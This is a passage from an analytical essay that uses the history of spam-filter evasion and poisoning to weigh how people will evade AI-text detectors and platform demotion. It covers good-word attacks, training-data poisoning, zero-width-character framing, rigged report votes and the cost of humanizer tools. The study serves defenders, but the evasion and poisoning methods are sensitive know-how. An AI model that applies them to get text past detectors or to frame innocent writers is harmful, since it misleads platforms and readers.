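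One spam message that got past Graham's filter happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris". The first two are programming languages, and Graham had a friend called Morris. He pointed out that the message probably wouldn't have passed the filter of someone with different interests and friends.

Graham-Cumming tested the argument on his own filter in 2004 and reported the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam message without feedback, only 0.04% of the versions got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone opens the message. He sent 10,000 versions to a single user and trained a second filter on which ones had arrived. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

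The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled some programmers on a Python mailing list. One reply in the thread *spam classification breaker* suggested that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Graham was therefore right that the best words are personal, but wrong that spammers can't find them. But sending 10,000 messages to learn one person's words is hardly practical, and blocking remote images stops the method.

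If a recipient had a public presence online, spammers could take words from the web pages where that person's email address appeared. This was easier than using feedback, but less effective. Graham-Cumming (2004) reported in *spam classification breaker* that around 40% of the uncommon words near his own address on the web were "pure ham" ("ham" is filter writers' slang for legitimate mail). A program that was already collecting addresses from web pages could collect the words too.

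Adding common words to spam got it past one filter but not another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) made 1,000 versions of one short spam message for each number of added words they tested. When they added 100 common English words, 943 of the 1,000 versions passed SpamBayes, an open-source filter, as legitimate mail. None passed CRM114, however many words they added. CRM114 also uses sequences of words, which may be why adding individual words didn't help.

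Wittel and Wu had trained both filters on public collections of mail. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, repeated the SpamBayes test with public mail and got a similar result, with 781 of 1,000 versions containing 100 common words passing as legitimate. When he trained SpamBayes on his own mail, none passed, whether he added 10 words or 400. The words still had some effect, since SpamBayes marked about half of the versions with 100 words as "unsure". Switching to his own mail also changed the spam examples, and the original message scored as more clearly spam even before he added any words. Even so, this is good evidence that a personal filter is hard to beat by guessing.

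A platform that wants to demote machine-written text presumably runs much the same detector on everyone's posts, like the shared filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. This makes evasion easier, because once one author finds an edit that works, others can copy it. A post also has to pass the detector only once to reach many readers, whereas a spammer facing personal filters has to get past each recipient's filter separately.

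### Feedback and retraining for AI text

The spam experiments suggest that feedback will make evasion easy for people who publish AI text. Feedback reduced the number of words a spammer had to add to get past one filter from 112 to 29, and to get past the other from 149 to 9. Graham-Cumming therefore advised companies that sell filters to block web bugs, which can give spammers this feedback.

View counts give an author some information about silent demotion, though not a clear answer. Lowd and Meek considered a filter that sometimes gives the wrong answer on purpose, and concluded that a spammer could send more tests and average the results. An author could similarly average views across posts. Suppose that normal posts average 1,000 views and demoted ones 600, and that the standard deviation in each group is as large as the average. An author would need about 34 posts in each of two styles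 for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. That would take about eight months for someone who posts twice a week, or two days for an agency that posts daily from 50 similar accounts.

Platforms could tell authors less, but authors whose posts the detector wrongly flags need to know so they can object. A clear notice helps both these authors and evaders.

The contest should also depend on whether detectors retrain faster than evaders adapt. A single new model can put a detector out of date, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with Meta's. Retraining also needs correctly labelled examples of what got through. Most people recognise spam when they see it, so every message that got past Graham's filter could become a new example with one click, although users can also mislabel messages on purpose. A disguised AI post may fool its readers as well as the detector, and then nobody reports it.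 But developers of AI detectors can run the models and humanizers themselves, so they know for certain that a machine wrote the results. This works only for tools they know about and can access.

Language models also let spammers automate rewriting that they once had to do by hand. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a filter might catch good word attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words, but that a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into plausible text. In 2003, Graham thought that rewriting the pitch in less spammy language was the only strategy likely to succeed. He wasn't very worried, because it was a lot of work and spammers' software couldn't do it: "It would take AI to do that." A chatbot can now rewrite every message differently, which leaves fewer repeated phrases for a retrained filter to learn.

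## Can the people being filtered corrupt the filter itself?

Poisoning changes the filter itself by corrupting the examples or labels it learns from, whereas a good-word attack gets a message past the filter without changing it.

Spammers can corrupt a filter if it is retrained on mail they send. A filter trained once, on mail collected in private, would avoid this but go out of date, so in practice filters keep learning from recent mail, much of which spammers write. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley studied this problem by imagining an organisation that retrains its filter every week on everything its staff receive. Checking the labels by hand wouldn't protect the filter, because the attacker's messages really are spam and the staff would label them correctly.

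Attackers may want a spam filter to make either kind of error. When it misses spam, people read the advertisement. False alarms hide legitimate mail, so a company could use them to send its rivals' bids for a contract to the junk folder. With enough false alarms, people turn the filter off and see the advertisements too.

| | To make the filter miss spam | To make it block legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
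| Evading or fooling a fixed filter | Add good words to the spam | Add suspicious features to someone else's text |
| Poisoning | Get spam into the legitimate examples | Get innocent words into the spam examples |

Someone can make another person's writing look suspicious to a detector by inserting zero-width characters, which readers can't see. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) did this to human-written documents. A simple AI-text detector set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents flagged 98% of the altered ones. Removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%.

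### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, asked what would happen if spammers padded their messages with very common English words and people then trained their filters on the results. If half of all mail is spam, the filter estimates the chance that a message containing the word *t* is spam as

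*P*(spam | *t*) = *P*(*t* | spam) / [*P*(*t* | spam) + *P*(*t* | legit)]

Suppose "morning" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. The estimated probability that a message containing it is spam is 9%, so the word counts in a message's favour. Spammers then add 100 words to every message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 that includes "morning". The word now appears in about 10% of spam, the estimate rises to about 50%, and "morning" no longer helps legitimate mail.

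Stern and colleagues ran this attack on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for a basic naive Bayes filter and from 94.5% to 84.5% for one that ignored uninformative words. Those figures imply that the share of legitimate messages blocked roughly tripled, from about 3.6% to 9.8% for the first filter and from about 1.2% to 3.7% for the second.

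The attack did not get more spam through. Both filters caught 99.6% of the spam before the attack and all of it afterwards. Stern and colleagues therefore doubted that anyone would try it. All the biggest spammers would have to take part, and any who dropped out would get more mail through than those who kept padding their messages. Filters already trained on a lot of clean mail would also change very slowly.

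### One message in a hundred

Nelson and colleagues showed that a single attacker could do the damage by putting far more words in each message. They attacked SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Wittel and Wu had tested. It scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message never weakens the attack. The best attack message would therefore contain every possible word. Nelson's team approximated it with a dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks.

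Nelson and colleagues added 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled 1% of it. With the Usenet list, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which they considered enough to make the filter unusable.

Nelson and colleagues note that the Usenet attack was small only in its number of messages. At 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have contained about 3.2 times as many, or roughly three-quarters of all the words in the training set. Each attack message was as long as a novel, so a limit on message length would have stopped the attack. The researchers say an attacker could adjust to such a limit, but they didn't test this.

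One defence checks each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message, compares their errors on mail with known labels, and rejects the message if it does too much harm. Each dictionary attack message caused the small filters to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 extra errors. A cut-off between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the trial.

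The defence failed against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, including the names of the rival's company, products and staff. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the damage doesn't show up when the defence tests the filter on old mail.

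### Why false alarms are cheaper to cause

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had reviewed the published attacks and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He also tried a new attack, which aimed to get spam through by making every spammy word look rarer. Many filters measure how common a word is in spam by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it by the total number of spam messages. An attacker can inflate that total by sending dummy messages. If 20% of spam contains "mortgage" and the attacker sends 100 dummy messages for every real one, the figure drops to 0.2%.

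Each of his dummy messages had a real spam header and a body of one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". He fed them, along with 10,075 messages from his own mail, to a filter that automatically retrained on its own decisions. After 341,700 dummies, the share of spam that the filter caught had fallen from 99.8% to just under 97%. The attack got 101 spam messages through, about one for every 3,400 dummies, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

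The 2008 attack needed only 101 messages to ruin a filter, so attacks that cause false alarms are no longer "impractical". "Defeatable" is more accurate, since the rejection test stopped the broad attack completely, though it had no effect on the targeted one.

The two attacks differ so much in difficulty partly because a spammer can reach some examples more easily than others. Anyone can add to the spam examples by sending spam. Making spam look innocent is easiest if the attacker can add to the legitimate examples, which requires someone to mislabel the attacker's email as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't arrange this, and noted that the attacks would be more powerful if they could.

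### Voting for your own spam

Webmail services let users mark a message in the junk folder as "not spam", and they use these votes to correct their filters. At Yahoo Mail, 63% of "not spam" votes came from users who never voted "spam", according to *The Economics of Spam* (2012) by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley. An honest user might rescue the occasional newsletter and delete junk without reporting it, but it would be odd for such users to cast most of the votes.

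Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, analysed four months of votes and found 1.1 million accounts that seemed to be voting on behalf of spammers, using a method with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They thought spammers had taken over other people's accounts, whereas Rao and Reiley describe sleeper accounts that spammers created themselves. Either way, the false votes let spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer.

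Hotmail had a similar problem, and in 2010 Microsoft sued a bulk mailer for gaming its filters. Virus Bulletin (2010) reports that an associate of the mailer defended the messages by pointing out that many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. The mailer had apparently set up those accounts for that purpose.

### Readers can't see who wrote a text

People can label spam because they know which mail they don't want, but they still make mistakes. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes a project in which members of the public voted on whether old emails were spam. Several voters called a genuine US Airways promotion spam, and many thought a fraudulent PayPal message was legitimate. The PayPal message is the closer parallel to AI text because the voters had to judge who had sent it.

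LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button covers both posts that members believe are AI-generated and posts that look like low-effort automated content, according to TechSpot. A click can therefore mean either that a post is bad or that a machine wrote it. The reports would be reasonable labels, much like spam reports, if LinkedIn only wanted to demote posts that its members find worthless, but members have no direct way to know whether a machine wrote a post.

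People who try to identify AI text often go by style, but they disagree about which style gives it away. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from 74 students in Vermont with 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they thought contained AI text. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of opinions, while the editors, whose own rules require neutral writing, complained of promotional and opinionated language. Some students said grammatical mistakes gave AI away, and others said a lack of mistakes did.

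Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often react to text that doesn't fit its setting. They didn't check whether the tags were correct, and many may be, since chatbots could well write promotional encyclopedia entries. But a classifier trained on the tags would partly learn Wikipedia's norms, and one trained on the students' judgements would learn nearly the opposite about tone. The tags were also far from independent, since three editors placed 70% of them, and from July 2026 more than half of the stated reasons cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text.

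Reviewers can also use "AI-generated" simply as an insult. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, 36 of which accused the book of being machine-written. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 reviews, seven gave no evidence, and six were about guides to computer security exams, which follow a published list of topics and tend to be formulaic whoever writes them.

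Other reviewers had much better evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures that were obviously AI-generated. Dibia suggests that platforms should take accusations more seriously when several reviewers independently cite something concrete. This makes sense for books, but a 150-word post rarely contains anything concrete to cite.

### Machine text among the human examples

Detector developers can generate machine-written examples, but human-written ones are harder to get. One solution is to use old text. The detector in *DAMAGE* (2025) was trained on human writing from before 2022, and *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tests detectors on Kazakh, used public text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Even so, about a third of the human passages in a sample had defects after filtering, and some read like machine translation.

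A detector also can't learn from old text how people write now. A platform that wants current examples has to guess which recent posts are human, and the obvious candidates are those that its detector passed and nobody reported, which include disguised machine posts. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of machine-written posts and 1% of human ones, a ratio of 30. If a tenth of the supposedly human examples are really machine-written, the phrase appears in 3.9% of them, and the ratio drops to about 8. The detector gets worse at catching the posts that were already getting past it, even though nobody attacked it. Graham-Cumming's filter had a similar weakness, because it retrained on its own decisions.

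Detector datasets have had other labelling problems. Shill and Nandi found that two ready-made portions of DetectRL, a public dataset, confuse human and machine text in about a third of the human records. The error was accidental, and they avoided it by going back to the raw data. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) deals with machine-written examples that still contain the chatbot's opening remarks to the user. Detectors trained on these examples learned to rely on the remarks, so adding one to a human text could get it flagged. After the researchers cleaned the training data, the detector correctly classified 97.1% of human texts even when such remarks were added.

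### What will happen to report buttons?

The history of "not spam" votes suggests that people will try to manipulate any button whose clicks affect reach. For LinkedIn's button this is still a prediction, because no organised abuse of it seems to have come to light.

Broad poisoning would be difficult. Members clicked the button over a million times in about two weeks, so an attacker would need about 10,000 clicks to supply 1% of the reports, or 20 each from 500 accounts. An attacker could manage that, but it wouldn't have the effect that 1% had on SpamBayes, because the reported posts are of normal length and 1% of the reports would contain only about 1% of the words.

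Targeting one person would be much easier. If thirty accounts reported everything a rival consultant posts, their reports could outnumber the honest ones. If LinkedIn trains on the reports, its classifier could learn to treat the rival's favourite phrases as signs of slop. The attackers wouldn't have to guess the rival's words, as attackers on email filters did, because the posts are public.

LinkedIn says it has safeguards against unfair reporting, and faking a believable LinkedIn profile takes more work than opening a free email account. LinkedIn could also give less weight to accounts that always report the same people, or have editors review reported posts before the classifier learns from them. Editors would catch crude campaigns against good posts, but they would be less help to someone whose honest writing is a bit generic, because they can't tell whether a person wrote it either.

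That person is at risk even if every report is sincere. Suppose 1,000 posts share a polished, bulleted style that readers have learned to report, and 900 of them are machine-written. If the classifier flags them all, 10% of the flagged posts are by innocent people. If 800 of the machine-written posts then switch to a less suspicious style and the people who naturally write this way don't, half of the flagged posts are by innocent people. A spam filter would adjust as recipients corrected its mistakes, but readers here may keep reporting the style because it still looks like AI to them, and retraining on their reports would preserve the error.

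Some evidence suggests that detectors make more mistakes on writing by particular groups. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged posts from autism forums on Reddit more often than posts from other forums, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That detector predates ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to current ones, and the researchers had to assume that the forums' posters were autistic.

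A platform could look for this problem by adapting the rejection test from 2008. Before adopting a retrained classifier, it would run it on posts from before ChatGPT and check whether it flags more of them than the current one does, both overall and for particular kinds of writer. This would catch a classifier that had started flagging an old style of business writing. It would not show whether the classifier wrongly flags styles that people have picked up since, including any they have learned from chatbots.

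## When does it pay to evade a filter?

Evasion pays when the extra reach it brings, multiplied by what that reach is worth, exceeds the cost of the disguise. For a post that a platform may demote, this means

*R* × *d* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *v* > *c*

where

- *R* is the number of views the post would get without any demotion,
- *d* is the share of those views that demotion takes away,
- *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that the classifier flags the post without the disguise and with it,
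- *v* is what one more view is worth to the author, and
- *c* is the cost of the disguise, which includes any fee, the author's time and any damage to the text.

Everything before *v* is the extra reach. It is zero if the disguise doesn't change the chance of being flagged or if the author would have no readers anyway.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives the usual rule for advertising. A campaign makes money as long as the chance of a sale times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of delivering one more message. By the same reasoning, an author who can't afford to disguise text may still publish it undisguised if revenue from its remaining readers covers the cost of producing it.

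### What a spam message earned

To find out what spam earned, Kanich's team infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent a lot of it. Storm's operators passed instructions to these computers through relays. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the outgoing spam to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy website Storm was advertising. Anyone who tried to check out got an error message.

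Over 26 days in 2008, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The copied website had 10,522 visitors, and 28 tried to buy something, almost always a male-enhancement product. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails Storm tried to send.

Commercial spam senders charged just under $80 per million emails. At that price the campaign would have cost about $27,800, ten times what it could have brought in. The sender would also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy, so Kanich and colleagues estimate that sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to make financial sense.

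Storm kept sending the emails anyway, most likely because its operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paid no sending fee. Storm also sent emails to infect new computers, which only its operators had a reason to do, and the pharmacy emails went to much the same mix of addresses. The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day.

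These figures are based on 28 attempted purchases, and the researchers assume that all of them would have gone through. They also warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Even if the true revenue per message were several times higher, it would still be far less than a hundredth of a cent.

This limits what a spammer can spend on disguise. An extra thousandth of a cent per message comes to $10 per million messages, which is more than the campaign earned per million, so a spammer could not afford to have a person reword each one. Storm's templates filled in words from lists, which made every message different at almost no cost. The cost of finding good words can also be spread over many messages. Lowd and Meek's most thorough search took about 62,000 test messages, which would cost $5 at the commercial rate. Ten million messages would earn about $79 at Storm's rate, so the search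 could pay for itself.

### Blocking the sender

A mail server can reject a message based on the network address of the computer sending it, before checking the message's text. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo rejected about 80% of incoming mail this way. Adding good words to these messages doesn't change their chance of being blocked.

Spammers can switch to another computer, but they can't use it for long. Kanich's team found that 81% of the Storm computers that reported deliveries appeared at some point on one widely used blacklist. Most of these were listed before they received their instructions, and half of the others were listed within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's messages after it was listed, though this may be partly because filters had learned to recognise the messages.

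Spammers can get around the blacklists by sending spam from free webmail accounts, since no provider can refuse all the mail from another large provider. To stop programs from opening accounts, webmail companies required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and software supposedly can't. Spammers weakened this barrier by paying people to solve the puzzles, and Rao and Reiley report that the price of this service fell.

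Rao and Reiley also point to the concentration of email among a few large providers. A company that handles mail for hundreds of millions of people can notice within minutes that one address is writing to thousands of them. It can also collect far more spam reports than a small office, though this made it worthwhile for spammers to organise false "not spam" votes at Yahoo.

Content filters still kept a lot of spam out of recipients' inboxes. Gmail's servers accepted a significant share of Storm's emails, but only about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox. However, a spammer who can send email for almost nothing can make up for a better filter by sending more. Kanich and colleagues say that content filters led spammers to send more email and to vary their messages.

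Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earns spammers around $200 million worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States. With so little revenue, spammers are vulnerable to even a slight rise in their costs, which helps explain why researchers began looking for costs that spammers couldn't avoid by rewording or resending.

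### Cutting off the money

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything needed to turn a spam email into a sale. The link in the email needs a domain name and a server, and the shop needs a supplier to ship the goods and a bank to accept card payments. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and placed over 100 orders to see which companies were involved.

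Domain names and servers were easy to replace. Many domains cost less than $1 in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Banks were harder to replace. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, and a shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to find another. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks.

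Card networks and owners of counterfeited brands soon tried something similar. The brand owners bought goods undercover to find out which bank a shop used, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the results by placing their own orders. They looked at 48 merchant accounts that had fallen out of use after a complaint and 185 that had done so without one, and recorded what happened to their next order from the same seller.

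| | After a complaint | No complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Order went through a new bank | 69% | 45% |
| Order went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

The difference in failed orders is small, so complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Changing banks could still be very expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue to cover refunds. McCoy and colleagues say a seller forced to leave would probably lose this money, in many cases more than $1 million.

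Complaints worked best against counterfeit software, where they targeted every seller and continued when a seller switched to new accounts. In late 2011, a Russian-language forum participant wrote that all the programs paying people to advertise such software had closed. Pharmacies withstood complaints better. Some began disguising their card payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics, and the share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from around 10% in 2010 to almost half. Others asked new customers for photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now being completed.

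Sellers evaded the payment controls too, but doing so lost them customers or exposed them to large fines. Adding good words to an email takes almost no time or money. Blocking computers and bank accounts achieved much that reading messages could not, because spammers had to replace things that took time or money to get.

### The same sum for an AI post

Rewriting a short text with a humanizer can now cost as little as one cent, which is more than 1,000 times what the average message in the Storm campaign earned.

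The average understates what a delivered message earned, because most of Storm's messages never reached an inbox. Nobody knows how many did. If 5% arrived, each of those earned about 0.016 cents, and a one-cent rewrite would still have cost over 60 times as much. The rewrite would have broken even only if fewer than about 1 message in 1,300 was getting through. Gmail's rate was lower than that, but Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective filter, so the overall rate was probably much higher.

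Suppose instead that a social network post, which would normally get 10,000 views, loses 4,000 of them to demotion. If the author values views at $1 per thousand, the demotion costs $4, which is 400 times the price of the rewrite.

The rewrite won't always evade the classifier, which might have missed the original post anyway. If rewriting lowers the chance of a flag from 90% to 30%, the expected gain is 60% of $4, or $2.40. The value of $1 per thousand views is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it. The rewrite would pay for itself even if the author valued a thousand views at half a cent. At $1 per thousand, it would also pay for itself on a post that normally gets only 42 views.

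The author's time costs more than the fee. Two minutes spent pasting text into a humanizer and checking the result cost $1 at $30 an hour. Including this, the post needs about 4,200 normal views before the disguise is worthwhile. An agency can avoid most of this cost by connecting its software directly to the humanizer and not checking the results. Someone who cares about accuracy should check, since *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) found that commercial humanizers often change or drop facts.

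The two cases differ mainly because one rewrite of a post reaches all its readers, while a spammer needs a new version for nearly every recipient.

### What disguise costs now

Humanizers usually charge by the word, and their prices vary a lot. Undetectable AI is one of the best known. Toolradar's *Undetectable AI*, which tracks the company's prices, listed a plan of 10,000 words a month for $9.99 in October 2026. An undated customer story by the payment company Stripe describes ten plans, the largest allowing 380,000 words for $209. Toolradar found that a rival, AIHumanize, offered 50,000 words for $10. Smaller companies charge less, according to HumanizeKit's *AI humanizer pricing* and the price list of another small vendor, codaone.

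| Humanizer | Monthly plan | Cost of a 150-word post |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable AI, small plan | 10,000 words for $9.99 | 15 cents |
| Undetectable AI, largest plan | 380,000 words for $209 | 8 cents |
| AIHumanize | 50,000 words for $10 | 3 cents |
| HumanizeKit | 100,000 words for $9.99 | 1.5 cents |
| codaone, billed yearly | 500,000 words for $31.99 | 1 cent |

These costs assume the customer uses the whole monthly allowance. Someone who buys Undetectable AI's small plan and humanizes four posts a month pays about $2.50 for each. Longer documents also cost more to humanize. *Triospect* (2026), a study of detection methods, spent about $500 humanizing 765 documents with three commercial tools, or about 65 cents per document.

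An occasional user may not have to pay anything. HumanizeKit rewrites 1,000 words a day for free, enough for six short posts. An author can also ask an ordinary chatbot for a rewrite, which takes only one more request if the chatbot wrote the post. *Triospect* used two prompts for such rewrites, one to vary the sentences and vocabulary and the other to copy the style of a reference text.

A buyer can't tell from a low price whether the disguise works, and the vendors' own claims are advertising. Undetectable AI offers a refund if its output is flagged as not human, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The refund offer reduces the buyer's risk with commercial detectors, but it is less useful against a platform that demotes posts silently, because the buyer has no flag to show.

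### Links and meanings

An email that sells pills has to lead the reader to a place to buy them. The spammer can change every word of the message, but the link has to keep working for some time. About 10% of the visits to the copied pharmacy site came between a week and a month after the email was sent. Once a filter lists a domain as a pill seller's, it can block every message that links there, however the message is worded.

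Spammers also tried to hide their links. Of the links that Levchenko's team followed, 32% redirected the visitor at least once, often through a hacked website or a throwaway domain. At Storm's rate, it takes about 127,000 messages to earn a dollar, so even a $1 domain has to stay off blacklists for at least that many messages to cover its price.

People who post AI text can often change everything except its meaning. A consultant who posts about leadership, for example, hopes that a reader will remember the name and get in touch months later. The post needs no link, and it can serve this purpose just as well with different vocabulary, sentence structure and order of points. A detector then has to identify the text as AI-generated from features that the consultant is free to change.

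This difference doesn't apply to all AI text. Owners of pages written to attract search traffic usually earn money from advertisements or sales commissions, and whoever pays them could stop. YouTube uses this approach when it limits what creators can earn from AI-generated copies. A post that promotes a product also has to name or link to it, as spam does.

Platforms can track accounts too. LinkedIn's check on how fast an account comments is more like blocking a sender than filtering messages by their content. It should work well against automated accounts that post hundreds of times a day. It won't catch someone who posts one machine-written article a week under their own name, because ordinary users behave the same way.

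### Who keeps posting?

Under the break-even condition, a penalty should affect different authors very differently. An operator whose program writes comments is in a different position from the consultant. Each comment gets 20 views, worth 50 cents per thousand, so it earns one cent. If demotion takes 40% of the views, the operator loses 0.4 cents per comment. A one-cent rewrite would cost more than it could recover, so the operator has to accept the loss or stop. Stopping is better if each comment costs more than 0.6 cents to produce and post.

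Now suppose one in every 100,000 views brings the consultant a client worth $5,000. A view is then worth 5 cents, and losing 4,000 views costs $200. The consultant can afford any humanizer on the market, or an hour with a human editor.

A penalty should therefore drive out the cheapest bulk text first and leave machine-written posts by people with more to gain from each view. Readers benefit if most of what disappears is worthless. The remaining posts may also be better on average, since a consultant who wants clients has some reason to write sensibly. But a fraudster looking for one rich victim also has a lot to gain from each view, and will pay to make the text hard to detect.

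The prediction about bulk text assumes that disguising a cheap comment costs more than the disguise can recover, which may not remain true. HumanizeKit already sells a plan with unlimited words for $29.99 a month. Someone who used it for 30,000 comments in a month would pay 0.1 cents for each, and the disguise would be worth buying if it prevented at least a quarter of the loss from demotion. At that price, limiting how much an account can post would keep out more bulk text than a detector would.

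Penalties should also increase the demand for disguise, though they didn't create it. *DAMAGE* traces the "explosion" of humanizers to a 2023 study by researchers including some at Google, which showed that a paraphrasing model could get machine text past detectors. LinkedIn announced its penalty three years later. Students are part of the market: codaone recommends its free plan to them, and Scribbr, which proofreads essays and dissertations, offers both an AI detector and an *AI Humanizer*, so a customer can check a text and disguise it on the same website.

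Undetectable AI advertised more than 22 million users in March 2026, though many of them may never have paid. In a promotional customer story, Stripe reports that the value of Undetectable AI's sales grew by 210% in a year, and gives crackdowns by search engines and social networks as one reason people need the product. Stripe doesn't say how many customers came for that reason. But an author who is demoted on LinkedIn can already buy tools for evading detection, because companies sell them to students and search marketers.

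People who write their own posts can also become customers, because the condition doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If a classifier keeps flagging someone's handwritten posts, that person loses the same $4 per post as an author who used a chatbot, and can recover it with the same one-cent rewrite.

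## What does theory predict authors will do when a detector decides their reach?

The break-even condition assumes a finished text and a fixed detector. But a penalty can also change whether an author uses AI, and a platform can anticipate authors' reactions when it chooses its rule. Computer scientists model this as a game between someone who sets a rule and people who respond to it.

### A filter that expects the attack

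*Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, describes an early version of the game in which a spammer knows exactly how a naive Bayes filter scores every word. The spammer gains 20 points for getting a message through and loses 1 for each word added. The spammer therefore adds the words the filter most strongly associates with legitimate email until the message passes, or adds none if that would take more than about 20. On a test set with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it.

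Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. This filter missed only 93 of the altered spam messages. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, it missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

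The recovery is so complete partly because the new filter was given the spammer's costs and word list. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side would know this much in practice.

They also let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, and the contest never reached a stable state. Once spammers used a good word heavily, the retrained filter stopped counting it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the word, so it appeared mostly in legitimate mail, and the next filter counted it as a good word again. An AI detector trained only on recent text could go through the same cycle with words like "delve". Keeping older examples in the training set should help prevent this.

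### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general theory of this kind of contest. In one of its examples, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

In the game, a rule-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can then change their own features, with a deduction from their payoff for doing so. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people will change their features to gain acceptance if the deduction is less than 2. The rule-maker tries to classify people correctly by their original features.

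When costs take a simple form, such as the price of the extra books, the rule-maker's best strategy is to make the cutoff stricter by about as much as people are willing to fake. Suppose handwritten posts score up to 50 on a detector, machine-written posts score at least 65, and authors are willing to lower a score by at most 20 points. If the detector flags everything above 60, any machine-written post that starts at 80 or below can get through. If it flags everything above 40, no machine-written post can get through, because even the lowest-scoring one can only get down to 45. But people whose handwritten posts score between 40 and 50 now have to edit them to pass.

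A stricter threshold works only if there is a limit to what people can fake. If a one-cent humanizer can lower any post's detector score to zero, no threshold separates the two groups.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers lose more by removing a link than by changing the length of a review. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little simulated gaming and the assumed losses were somewhat wrong. The test doesn't show how real spammers would respond, but it supports relying on features that spammers lose a lot by changing. A post without a link has few of those, as the previous section explained.

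When costs are more complicated, finding a nearly optimal rule is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule. A platform that tries to anticipate how authors will respond therefore has to rely on approximations.

### Gaming or improvement?

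Buying unread books is "gaming", because it changes the measurement without helping the child. If the parents read the books to the child, the child might do better at school. Researchers call this "improvement", and Jagadeesan and colleagues describe a separate line of work on distinguishing it from gaming.

The same edit to AI text can count as improvement or gaming, depending on what the platform wants to demote. Suppose a detector looks for invented references, and an author removes them from a chatbot's draft. The post is now better, but a machine still wrote it. The edit is an improvement if the platform is targeting low-quality posts, but gaming if it is targeting machine-written ones. In the second case, the author can only improve by the platform's standard by doing more of the writing.

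### When authors can choose how much AI to use

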